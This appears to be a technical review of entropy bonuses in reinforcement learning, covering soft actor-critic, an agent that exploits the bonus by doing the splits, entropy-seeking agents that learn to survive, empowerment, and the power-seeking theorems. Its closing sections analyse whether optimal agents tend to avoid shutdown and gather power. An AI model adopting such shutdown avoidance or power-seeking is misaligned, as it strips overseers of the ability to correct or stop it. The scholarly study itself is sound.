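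The soft-optimal agent in the two-door example prefers the room behind door B, even though the example has no endings, because the bonus varies from state to state. It is up to 0.139 units per step in the room and zero behind door A. Removing endings or subtracting an average cancels the part of the bonus that all states share but leaves these differences in place. An agent trained with SACZero would still take door B 92% of the time, because the subtraction lowers the value of both doors equally. An agent trained with SACLite would take door B about once in 22,000 trials.

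### The robot that did the splits

Yu and colleagues also found reward inflation in BipedalWalker, a less artificial task in which a simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 units for walking to a distant goal. The robot loses 100 units if it falls, and the episode ends. Soft actor-critic learned much more slowly than SACZero and had a lower score after 5 million training steps. At 2 million steps, Yu and colleagues found a failure in which the robot did the splits on the ground and stayed there. It neither advanced nor fell, so the episode ran to its limit of 1,600 steps.

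The timing suggests that the entropy bonus helped produce this behavior. It began just after 1 million steps, when the bonus was still positive and longer episodes earned more of it. By about 1.2 million steps the automatic adjustment of α had reduced the bonus, and at 2 million it was very small, but the robot was still doing the splits. By then the posture was mostly left over from earlier training, so someone who measured only the current bonus would have wrongly concluded that entropy had nothing to do with it.

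A robot might also stay still to avoid the 100-unit penalty. However, SACLite and SACZero faced the same penalty and soon stopped behaving this way. SACLite also outperformed SACZero on a harder version of the task with pits, stairs and other obstacles, so the entropy reward did harm beyond reward inflation.

### Results on 26 tasks

In the larger study, Yu and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with SACLite and SACZero on 26 continuous-control tasks, including the two walkers. They started α at 1 and let each algorithm adjust it. They kept the other settings the same within each task and again used nine seeds.

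| Tasks | Can episodes end? | Soft actor-critic compared with SACLite |
|---|---|---|
| 4 robot-arm tasks | No | Much worse on two |
| 4 tasks with walkers, a lander and a racing car | Yes | Worse on both walkers |
| 4 locomotion tasks | Yes, in three | Very similar |
| 8 tasks from the DeepMind control suite | No | Much worse on three, similar on five |
| 6 navigation tasks with a safety limit | No | Slower on four; on two it had trouble meeting the limit |

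Soft actor-critic did badly on several tasks that have no endings, where a constant bonus should be harmless. Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the average bonus changes as α changes, so the critic has to learn a moving target. The other is that the bonus draws the agent toward behavior unrelated to the task. SACZero helps separate these explanations because it removes the changing average but keeps the differences between states. It did about as well as SACLite at pushing a box with a robot arm, which suggests that the moving target was the problem there. It did clearly worse than SACLite at sliding a puck and picking up a box, which suggests that the remaining differences distracted the agent.

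Starting α at 0.1 helped soft actor-critic on the easier walker and the lander but hurt SACLite on the harder walker, apparently because that task needed more randomness early in training. Lowering α reduces both the entropy cost and the entropy reward, so it may reduce useful exploration along with the unwanted credit for entropy.

Haarnoja and colleagues presented exploration and robustness as advantages of the maximum-entropy objective. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that entropy cost provides most of both. To test robustness, they trained agents to cross a square field and then placed an L-shaped obstacle in their way. Over 500 episodes, the average return was 9.68 for SACLite and 9.46 for soft actor-critic, where the best possible return without the obstacle was about 10.3. This was a single simple task, and they present the robustness results as preliminary.

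The learning curves are indirect evidence about option-keeping. They show that counting future entropy often lowers task reward, but slow or unstable learning can also lower it. SimpleChain and the splits are stronger evidence, because in those cases Yu and colleagues identified what the agent was doing to collect the bonus.

### Later tests

*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) extended the comparison to discrete actions. The 2019 discrete version of soft actor-critic had performed poorly on Atari. Removing entropy from the critic's target, with no other change, raised the algorithm's scores substantially across 20 games with five seeds each. On a scale where 1 is human performance, the modified algorithm averaged 0.92 over the middle half of its runs, compared with 0.78 for a standard form of deep Q-learning and 0.68 for PPO. The benefit persisted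 in 20 games from other consoles, which have much larger action sets.

When Asad and colleagues also removed entropy from the policy update, the score fell to about zero because the policy lost its randomness too early and stopped exploring. This agrees with Yu and colleagues, who attribute the benefit to entropy in the policy update. However, other algorithms that Asad and colleagues tested could do without it if they took more update steps and limited how far the policy moved.

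The original algorithm also performed well with a fixed α chosen separately for each game, so much of the damage came from combining entropy reward with automatic adjustment of α, not from entropy reward alone. Asad and colleagues also proved, for problems small enough to store in a table, that mismatched coefficients add an error to the soft value the algorithm achieves. With entropy cost alone, the bound on this error grows with α log|A|/(1−γ), the same expression as the ceiling on lost task reward. An algorithm without entropy reward thus gives up some soft value because its return no longer includes entropy.

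In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse on a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, and better on the other three. This comparison cannot separate the effect of entropy in the return from that of entropy in the policy update, because they ran PPO with an entropy coefficient of zero and the two algorithms differ in many other ways. More direct evidence of the effect of entropy in the return comes from a second critic, which they trained on the same experience without the entropy term. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, this critic favored steering back, while the soft critic favored an action that took the vehicle further off.

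In their small example, a soft-optimal agent prefers the bad state to the good one. With entropy cost alone and the same α of 1, the good state has a plain value of almost exactly 1 and the bad state a plain value of −1, so the agent goes to the good state about 88% of the time. It still chooses the bad state about 12% of the time because α is large compared with the rewards.

### Caution about future random actions

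An agent can also give up reward because it will act randomly later, even if the return has no entropy term. Many training methods make the agent explore by replacing its chosen action with a random one on a small fraction of steps. If the agent's value estimates take this into account, it prefers states where a random action does little harm.

Suppose door A still gives a reward of 1 but now leads to a ledge with four actions. Three keep the agent on the ledge. The fourth takes it over the edge, which gives a reward of −5 and returns it to the ledge at the next step. Door B leads to the same harmless room as before, and α is zero. An agent that always takes its best action never falls, so door A is worth 1. If the agent acts at random on one step in ten, it loses an average of 0.1 × ¼ × 5 = 0.125 units per step. Discounted from the moment of the choice, the total loss is 0.9 × 0.125/0.1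 = 1.125 units. Door A is now worth −0.125, so the agent prefers door B.

The preference depends on how the algorithm estimates value. Q-learning calculates value as if the agent will take the best action at every later step, so it values door A at 1 and the agent keeps falling off the ledge. Sarsa, a related algorithm, estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its random actions. Algorithms that do this are called on-policy, and they include A2C and PPO.

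Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, measured this difference on a grid with a cliff along the bottom. The penalty was 1 for each step and 5 for a fall, which also sent the agent back to the start. The agent acted at random on one step in ten. With Q-learning, it tended to take the shortest path, along the edge, and occasionally fell. With a variant of Sarsa, it soon learned to keep away from the edge.

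Fox and colleagues also tested their own algorithm, G-learning, which kept even further from the edge because it penalizes departures from a uniform policy at every future step, much as an entropy reward does. Near the cliff, the agent has to rule out downward moves, which makes its policy less uniform. Farther away, it can move more freely without incurring this penalty. The penalty shrinks during training, so the preference for staying away from the edge is strongest early on. An observer would see both the Sarsa and G-learning agents take a longer route, although Sarsa does so to avoid falls and G-learning mostly to avoid the penalty on predictable action.

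*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, contains a case that looks even more like planning. An agent on its way to a piece of gold can drink a flask of whisky, after which it acts at random on 90% of its steps. Sarsa learns to walk around the flask. The agent has only learned that drinking leads to low returns, though it seems to be protecting its future self from interference. Unlike the agent in the room, it does protect later task reward, so an observer who called this an investment would be partly right.

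Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, put a limit on how much this caution can cost. Let L be the largest loss, over all states, from acting randomly once and then behaving optimally. If the agent acts randomly with probability ε, and its value estimates are exact, it falls short of the best possible return by at most

εL/(1−γ).

On the ledge, one random action loses ¼ × 5 = 1.25 units on average, so the limit is 0.1 × 1.25/0.1 = 1.25 units. An agent that starts on the ledge loses exactly this much.

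Shani and colleagues also proved that a policy optimized for a given amount of random action never does worse when the agent acts randomly less often. But it may still be far from the best policy. If a tester switches off random actions after training, the agent at the doors will take door B every time and earn nothing, even though door A would now be worth 1 unit because the agent would never fall. The tester would see the agent consistently give up reward, with no visible randomness to explain it.

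Agents trained with entropy cost have a milder form of this caution, because a softmax policy very rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. At α = 0.1, an action that loses 5 units is about e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as each safe one, so the agent on the ledge practically never falls. Smaller losses do more damage because the agent incurs them more often. The worst case on this ledge is a fall that loses about 0.11 units, which lowers the value of door A only from 1 to 0.90. α would have to be about 1 for caution alone to cancel the reward at door A. With entropy reward, the original room outweighs the same reward once α passes 0.080.

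Entropy cost and entropy reward also have opposite effects on an agent's preference for a state when that state gains a slightly worse action. At α = 0.1, adding a second action that is worse by 0.1 units to a one-action state raises the state's soft value by 0.031 but lowers its plain value by 0.027, because the agent takes the worse action 27% of the time. An agent trained with entropy reward would therefore give up a little task reward to reach the state with the extra action, while an agent trained with entropy cost alone would give up a little to avoid it.

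## Survival and resource gathering in agents that receive no task reward

In the examples so far, the agent has always had some task reward to gain or lose, which makes it hard to see how much behavior can come from entropy alone. Suppose we remove the only task reward in the two-door example, the 1 unit at door A. The odds in favor of door B become 4⁹ to 1, so the soft-optimal agent takes door A about once in 262,000 trials. Its choice no longer depends on α, because there is no task reward to weigh against the entropy. In richer environments, agents of this kind find food, evade predators and learn to walk without any task reward.

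### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed such agents as a model of animal behavior. Most theories assume that animals move around to obtain rewards such as food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reverse this and suggest that animals eat so that they can keep moving around. Under their maximum occupancy principle (MOP), an agent maximizes

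V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (αH(Aₜ | sₜ) + βH(Sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ))],

where the sum runs over all future steps t. The first entropy is the policy entropy, with the same coefficient α as before. The second is the transition entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has chosen its action. Its weight is β. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that entropy is the only smooth measure of a path's variety that gives more credit to rarer paths and adds up from one step to the next.

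The best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = α log Σ exp((βH(S′ | s, a) + γE[V(s′)])/α),

where the outer sum runs over the available actions. This is the soft Bellman equation with βH(S′ | s, a) in place of the task reward. In most of their experiments α was 1 and β was 0, so the agent received credit only for its own future policy entropy.

The equation explains why these agents try to stay alive. The simulations represent death as a state with a single action, "stay", which the agent repeats forever. Like the state behind door A, it is worth zero. No state can be worth less, and any state in which the agent still has a real choice is worth more. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome even though it carries no penalty. (This depends on how the designers measure entropy. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues measured it relative to a uniform policy, the agent was indifferent to death and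 soon died.)

The difference in value can be large. With nine actions and γ = 0.99, an agent that could always choose freely would collect log 9, or about 2.2, at each step, for a total of 220. Suppose that one of its nine actions keeps it alive, in a state worth V, and the other eight kill it. It makes a fatal choice with probability

8 / (8 + exp(γV)).

An agent rewarded only for unpredictability becomes almost perfectly predictable when its survival is at stake. It makes a fatal choice about once in 2,500 trials if V is 10, and about once in 50 million if V is 20.

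### Storing energy in four rooms

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first tested this in a grid of four rooms. Each room measures five squares by five, and small openings connect it to two others. A food source lies in the corner furthest from the openings. The agent can stand still or move to any of the eight neighboring squares, which gives it nine actions, or fewer next to a wall. It can store up to 100 units of energy. Every step uses 1 unit, standing on food adds 10, and the agent dies when it runs out. The discount factor is 0.99, and episodes last up to 50,000 steps.

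They compared three agents:

- The MOP agent, with α = 1 and β = 0.
- A reward-seeking agent that received 1 unit for every step it was alive, plus a tiny extra reward at the food. It acted at random on 45% of its steps, a rate that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose so that it would survive about as long as the MOP agent.
- A random walker that always chose evenly among the available actions.

The MOP agent built up its energy and then traveled through all four rooms. It visited every square unless the food gave very little energy. The reward-seeking agent spent most of its time near one food source and usually missed part of the grid. The random walker died before seeing much of the grid.

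An agent trained with entropy cost alone would choose evenly among its actions, just as the random walker does, because without task reward or entropy reward every action has an estimated value of zero. Everything the MOP agent does to stay alive therefore comes from counting future entropy.

The MOP agent wandered when it had plenty of energy, but headed for food with little or no variation when its energy was low. With 5 units left, its policy on squares near the food assigned probability 1 to a single action.

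An agent that stores energy is making an investment whose return is entropy, not task reward. A corner square offers only four actions, and an agent that reliably stands still to eat earns almost no entropy, compared with up to 2.2 units per step in the middle of a room. Filling a nearly empty store takes about 11 steps, so the agent gives up as much as 24 units of entropy. It gets this back later, because the stored energy lets it move freely for about a hundred steps.

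An observer also cannot tell the agent's aim from how often it eats. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues varied the size of the MOP agent's energy store and found that it ate often when the store was small and rarely when it was large. They then gave an agent with an entropy bonus 1 unit of task reward for being at a food source, and varied α. This agent ate often when α was small and rarely when α was large, and its curve looked much like the MOP agent's. The two agents should differ when their stores are full, because the rewarded agent still gets reward for standing on the food, while the MOP agent has no reason to stay.

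Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, made the food less reliable. Their agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source empties and refills at random, and the agent has to visit it to find out whether it holds food. The agent can store 30 units of energy, and each meal adds at most 15. When the MOP agent had more than about 15 units, its policy was varied and it moved back and forth between the sources. Below that level, it went more directly to food.

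Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also compared the MOP agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek states that match built-in preferences and give clear information. They adjusted the randomness of the active inference agent's choices until its policy entropy and lifespan were close to those of the MOP agent. The MOP agent traveled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times. So acting unpredictably at each step is not enough to make an agent range widely. The MOP agent does so because its objective includes the choices it will have later.

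### Evading a predator, balancing a pole and walking

In a second grid, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added a predator that tends to move toward the agent and kills it on contact. The agent has a small home that the predator cannot enter, but the only food is outside, beyond an obstacle that the agent can circle in either direction. The agent must eat at least once every 15 steps or so to survive.

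The MOP agent often approached the predator and then circled the obstacle. The predator followed, leaving the food unguarded. The agent kept away from the predator when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was close to starving. An observer would probably describe the circling as luring the predator away to eat, although the agent received no reward for eating, escaping or surviving.

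A reward-seeking agent that received 1 unit per step alive also circled the obstacle, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise, while the MOP agent went each way about equally often. This difference comes from how the agents choose actions. A softmax policy divides its choices among routes of similar value, and would also do so for an agent with a survival reward. An even split therefore shows that the policy is random, but not what the agent is trying to achieve.

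The cartpole, a standard control problem, gave a similar contrast. A cart on a short track carries a hinged pole, and the agent pushes the cart left or right with a large or small force, or does nothing. In this version, the agent enters the one-action state if the cart reaches the end of the track or the pole leans more than 36 degrees. An agent with a survival reward kept the pole nearly upright, which is the safest position. The MOP agent also kept the pole from falling, but it moved the cart along much of the track and swung the pole from side to side, a motion Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing.

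To test whether the principle works when the agent has to learn from experience, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic and set all task rewards to zero. The only other condition was that a run ended if the robot's body dropped too low or rose too high. The robot learned to stay on its feet, walk, and sometimes jump and spin. In a version with an energy store and a food source, it went straight to the food and wandered only after eating. It reached the food faster than robots with a survival reward, one of which failed so often that the researchers left it out of the analysis.

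Because the robot's actions are continuous, whether survival is its best policy depends on the units of its controls. Its eight motors accept values from −1 to 1, which allows an entropy of up to 5.5 per step. On a scale from −0.1 to 0.1, the limit would be about −12.9, so the best policy would be to fall over immediately.

### Credit for unpredictable outcomes

When β is above zero, the agent also receives credit for outcomes it cannot predict. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighboring square. Agents with a larger β spent more time in the noisy room, while agents with a larger γ spent less, because they could not reliably reach food from it and, with a longer horizon, they gave more weight to the risk of starving.

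The agent learns nothing from the noise it seeks, though its behavior looks like curiosity. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a minimal example with two actions. One reveals an unknown fact about the environment, and that fact determines the action's outcome. The other leads to one of two states at random. Every later state has a single action. With α = β = 1, the informative action has a transition entropy of zero and the noisy one has log 2, so the agent chooses the noisy action two-thirds of the time, whereas an agent that valued information would choose the informative one.

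An agent credited for transition entropy can also seem to care about others. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent in a grid with a pet that moves at random and a fence that can confine the pet to one side. The agent can walk through the fence and open or close it with a lever. With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With β = 1, it was open almost all the time. They describe this as a basic form of altruism, since the agent gives up some chances to use the lever so that the pet can roam. However, the agent gains only because a roaming pet makes the next state harder to predict, so it would do the same for any object that moved at random.

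### A forerunner and the assumptions behind survival

The idea of deriving purposeful behavior from the variety of possible futures is older. In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed causal entropic forces, which act on a physical system according to

F = T∇S(x, τ).

Here S(x, τ) is the entropy of the paths the system could follow from x over a time τ, ∇ gives the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that the force pushes a system toward states with more available future paths, with all of those paths assumed equally likely. In simulations, the force produced behavior that looked intelligent, including some that resembled tool use by animals.

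Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the force can vanish. If a particle moves in random steps and the randomness is the same everywhere, its possible paths over ten steps have the same entropy wherever it starts, so S has no slope and the force is zero. Kappen showed that this holds for time steps of any length. In continuous time the force need not vanish, but it depends on a function that Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified.

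The behavior of MOP agents also depends on their surroundings. With β = 0, if every state offered the same n actions and none led to death, every state would be worth α log n/(1−γ) and the agent would move at random. The eating, fleeing and balancing depend on the walls, energy limits and fatal states that the designers put into the simulations. A designer can therefore often predict what an entropy-seeking agent will protect by looking for the states where it has no actions left.

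In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) questions how MOP treats death. A dying organism breaks down and becomes more disordered, so in physical terms death should be a state of high entropy, and an agent that sought entropy in general would be drawn to it. Kiefer concludes that MOP agents survive only because their designers separate the agents' actions from the rest of the system in advance.

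The objection is strongest when β is above zero. Suppose α = β = 1 and a living agent has nine actions, each with a deterministic outcome, so it earns at most log 9 per step. If its remains moved at random to one of ten equally likely states at every step, the dead agent would earn log 10 per step, so the agent would do best to die immediately. With β = 0, the agent earns nothing for physical disorder, and a dead agent has no choices. This argument then doesn't undermine the survival drive, but the drive depends entirely on the designers' list of available actions.

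### Empowerment and the effects of actions

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, gives an agent credit for control over what happens next. It treats the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the messages sent and the later states as the messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information the actions can carry about the later state:

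empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. H(S′) is large when the agent can reach many different states, and H(S′ | A) is large when its actions have unreliable effects.

Suppose an agent has four actions that lead to four different states. If it chooses evenly among them, H(S′) is log 4 and H(S′ | A) is zero, so its empowerment is log 4. If all four actions lead to the same state, both terms are zero, and so is its empowerment. The policy entropy of a soft-optimal agent is log 4 in both cases if the actions are equally valuable. The table adds two cases with unreliable actions.

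| Where the four actions lead | Policy entropy | Empowerment | Policy entropy minus transition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different states | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| The same state | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| The intended state 70% of the time, each of the other three 10% | 1.386 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| One of four states at random, whatever the action | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the credit a MOP agent would receive with α = 1 and β = −1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest a negative β as an approximation to empowerment. This approximation works for unreliable actions, but it still gives full credit for four actions that all do the same thing.

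The room behind door B is such a case. Every action there leads back to the room, so its empowerment is zero, as it is for the state behind door A. An agent that estimates empowerment correctly has no reason to give up 1 unit to enter the room. If an agent enters anyway and its actions there are interchangeable, empowerment can explain the choice only if the agent misjudged their effects. If each action led to a different part of the room, empowerment and policy entropy would both favor door B.

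Empowerment usually covers several actions in a row, and it then differs from action entropy even when every action has a distinct effect. From the middle of a five-by-five room, an agent with nine actions has 81 possible sequences of two moves, but they lead to only 25 different squares. The entropy of its actions over two steps can reach log 81, or 4.39, while its two-step empowerment is log 25, or 3.22. Empowerment is lower because different routes can end on the same square. For the same reason, it does not add up from step to step, so designers cannot write it as a bonus for each step in a Bellman equation. They have to compare whole sequences of actions, and there are already 59,049 of these for five moves.

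### Why empowerment agents behave predictably

A standard empowerment agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the state with the highest value. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this rule in the four rooms, looking five steps ahead. The agent preferred the middle of a room, from which it could reach many squares, and went to the food when its energy was low. It alternated between these two places and visited little of the rest of the grid. On the cartpole, it kept the pole close to upright, where small pushes have large effects. They concluded that empowerment agents tend toward deterministic behavior, with randomness coming only from ties and calculation errors.

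The empowerment agent's short lookahead is one of two features of the test that contribute to this result. It looked only five steps ahead, while the MOP agent's effective horizon was 100 steps. The same limit affected Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's experiment, in which an empowerment agent stayed near one of two food sources. The sources were eight moves apart, so an agent looking five moves ahead could not take the other one into account. The researchers decided against looking ten moves ahead because of the computation required. With five actions, there would have been about 9.8 million sequences for each state instead of 3,125.

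The other feature is the rule for choosing actions. As Kiefer points out, the information in the definition of empowerment can also be written as

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′),

so maximizing it favors varied actions as long as their results reveal which action the agent took. With four actions and four different outcomes, the maximum requires choosing evenly among all four. The agents in these experiments use that even distribution only to calculate how good a state is, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note. They then always move to the best state. An agent that applied a softmax to empowerment would behave less predictably, so part of the contrast is between two ways of choosing and not between two goals.

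Kiefer works on active inference. Among empowerment researchers, the strongest defense of empowerment comes from *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), which Polani wrote with three colleagues. The paper addresses causal entropic forces, but its argument also applies to MOP. One generalized form of empowerment measures how much the agent's next action can change the path that follows, and ignores variation the agent does not control. On this view, a varied future has no value to an agent if it would be just as varied whatever the agent did. The noisy room is the clearest example, since a MOP agent with a positive β is drawn to it even though its actions there have no reliable effect.

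The argument also counts against MOP agents with β = 0, which give full credit to actions that make no difference. Standard empowerment agents are still more predictable than MOP agents, and this matters if the aim is to explain the variety of animal behavior. But predictable behavior is not a defect in an agent that is meant to keep control of its situation. In an unstable situation, such as balancing an upright pole, keeping control may require the agent to make the same correction every time.

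## When keeping options open is real foresight

An agent can have a good reason to give up reward for more choices even if it earns nothing for entropy or empowerment. Suppose each door leads to a storeroom. Door A still pays 1 unit, but its storeroom holds only water. Door B pays nothing, and its storeroom holds water and fuel. At the next step the agent learns which of the two it needs, with equal chances, and then takes one item. The item it needs gives 3 units of task reward and the other gives nothing. With γ = 0.9 and no entropy bonus, the doors are worth

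door A: 1 + 0.9 × ½ × 3 = 2.35

door B: 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.70.

The agent does best to give up the unit at door A. If it had to name an item before learning what it needed, door B would be worth only 1.35. The other 1.35 units are the option value, the extra task reward an agent can expect because it can still choose later. For a choice at the next step,

option value = γ (E[max r(a)] − max E[r(a)]),

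where E averages over what the agent might learn. Option value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

The room with four interchangeable actions has no option value. If the storeroom behind door B held two crates of water instead, door B would be worth 1.35 and the agent should take door A. The same is true if the agent finds out what it needs only after taking an item. With less uncertainty, such as a 0.9 probability that the agent will need water, the option value falls to 0.27 and door A is again better.

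Economists have studied both parts of this example. In 1979 David Kreps analyzed a "preference for flexibility", which means ranking a menu at least as high as any smaller menu it contains. He added the condition that items that add nothing to a menu also add nothing to a larger menu that contains it. A person who satisfies both conditions acts as if they are unsure of their future tastes and plan to pick the best item once they know them. A second copy of an item has no value to them.

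Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible choices in 1974. Suppose a planner can develop a valley now, for a benefit of 0.5 this year and 4 next year. Preserving it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, and the planner will know which by next year. Without discounting, developing now gives 4.5, and a firm decision to preserve gives 3 on average. Waiting gives 5 on average, because the planner can then choose the better option. A planner who compares only the first two figures will develop too soon. This argument for delay holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk.

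### What the power-seeking theorems prove

An optimal agent may also head for a state with many options when it knows exactly what it wants and will use only one of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied what an observer should expect from an optimal agent if the observer knows the layout of the environment but not the agent's reward function. They define the power of a state as

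power(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the highest return available from the state, R(s) is the reward at the state itself, and E averages over possible reward functions. The factor in front converts the total to a reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can move to either of two final states and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three final states, it is 3/4. If those three are one step further away, the power is (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is above 2/3 only when γ is above 2/3. An observer who retrained an agent without an entropy bonus at longer horizons could therefore see it start to favor the larger set of options, much as the soft-optimal agent starts to favor door B.

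The two cases differ when actions are copies. Turner and colleagues treat actions with the same results as a single action, so the room behind door B has a power of 1/2, the same as the state behind door A. If the four actions led to four different places where the agent could stay, the room's power would be 4/5.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the main theorem from the 2021 version of the work. The theorem applies when two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way and, after some relabeling of states, the larger region offers every pattern of visits that the smaller one does. For any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among states then favor the larger region as favor the smaller one, whatever the value of γ. The same holds if the observer starts with a probability distribution over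 reward functions. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses "tend to" in this sense, so optimal policies tend to take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions.

In a deterministic environment, an agent that knows its reward function goes straight to its favorite final state and would lose nothing if the others disappeared. The theorem therefore does not show that the agent values having options. It holds because four final states are more likely than one to include the agent's favorite.

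Power becomes option value when the agent doesn't yet know its task. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives tasks at intervals and should spend the time between them moving to the state with the highest average optimal value. Suppose the agent at the doors learns its task only after going through, and the task gives each place a reward per step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With one place behind door A and four behind door B, door A is worth 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 on average and door B is worth 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, so giving up the immediate reward of 1 is a good investment. If the four actions behind door B all led to the same place, door B would be worth only 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the agent should take door A.

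An action that gives an agent more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with a very short horizon (γ = 0.12) and rewards that are more often high than low. In it, for about 91% of reward functions, moving to a state with no further choice is better than moving to one that offers a choice.

### Agents that do not maximize reward

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to agents that aren't optimal. In its simplest example, Pac-Man ends up with an apple, with a cherry, or dead. If a utility function ranks death first, swapping the utilities of death and the apple produces one that ranks the apple first, and swapping those of death and the cherry produces one that ranks the cherry first. So at least twice as many utility functions favor staying alive as favor dying.

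The proof uses only the fact that the swaps redirect the agent's choice. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if rearranging its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has n rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and these are all distinct, then at least n times as many settings favor the larger set. The result covers an agent that maximizes utility and a simple learner that tries each action and then repeats the best. It also covers a rule that chooses at random, though its parameters make no difference, but not a rule that always takes the same action. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that at least half of the reassignments favor the larger set. Turner and Tadepalli raised this to three-quarters in one of its examples.

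Which set counts as larger depends on what the rule compares. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. An agent that compares rewards for its first action alone prefers one of the other four actions under at least four times as many reward functions as it prefers "down". If every action except "down" kills the player, this agent tends to die, whereas an agent that plans for final outcomes tends to climb down and live. A rule that compares individual actions also counts interchangeable actions separately, so it can favor a set of them, as a soft-optimal agent does.

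### Thorstad's objections and Tarsney's reply

Writers on AI risk have used these theorems to argue that advanced AI systems would seek power over people. Thorstad objects that the theorems suggest only that agents will often preserve options and avoid shutdown, which is far from a drive to disempower humanity. As the theorems define power, an agent that wants to save whales also seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

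Thorstad also argues that possible rearrangements of an agent's rewards don't influence what it does. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down. Thorstad compares this to someone who can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Adding crimes to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favor a crime, but it hardly makes a decent person more likely to commit one. An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that designers choose rewards with some judgment, so a count of all possible rewards is a poor guide to the agents they will build.

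A third objection resembles the problem of copied actions. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different stages of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there, so designers could use it as a safe substitute for shutdown. If a capable agent would instead regard its states as much the same, their number should not matter, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid it.

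Turner and colleagues merge actions that have the same result, but they count every state separately. If the four places behind door B always had equal rewards, the best of them would have an average reward of 1/2, not 4/5. A defender of the theorems can answer Thorstad by counting only outcomes that the agent values differently. This is reasonable, but an observer then has to know which outcomes those are, and can't learn this from the layout of the environment.

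In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim in a framework that avoids the problem of copied actions. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a set of probabilities over final outcomes. One position is more powerful than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Copying an action adds no lottery, so it adds no power. If an agent's utility function is random, and swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function, the agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

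A stronger result covers resources such as money or energy. If these resources let the agent improve on every lottery it had, whatever its goals, it will choose them with probability 1. It will also accept some loss or risk to get them, so it may make a reward sacrifice. Free information can also add lotteries, because the agent can base its action on what it learns. The agent that waits to find out whether it needs water or fuel therefore gains power in Tarsney's sense.

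Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict the likelier choice in every case. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome, with a utility of 0 for that one and 1 for the others, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 0.92 in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has an expected utility of 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so the two agents choose differently. An observer therefore has to know something about an agent's goals to predict its choice. Prediction is easier when one position gives the agent a good chance of nearly absolute power, since that is close to the best position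 for almost any goal.

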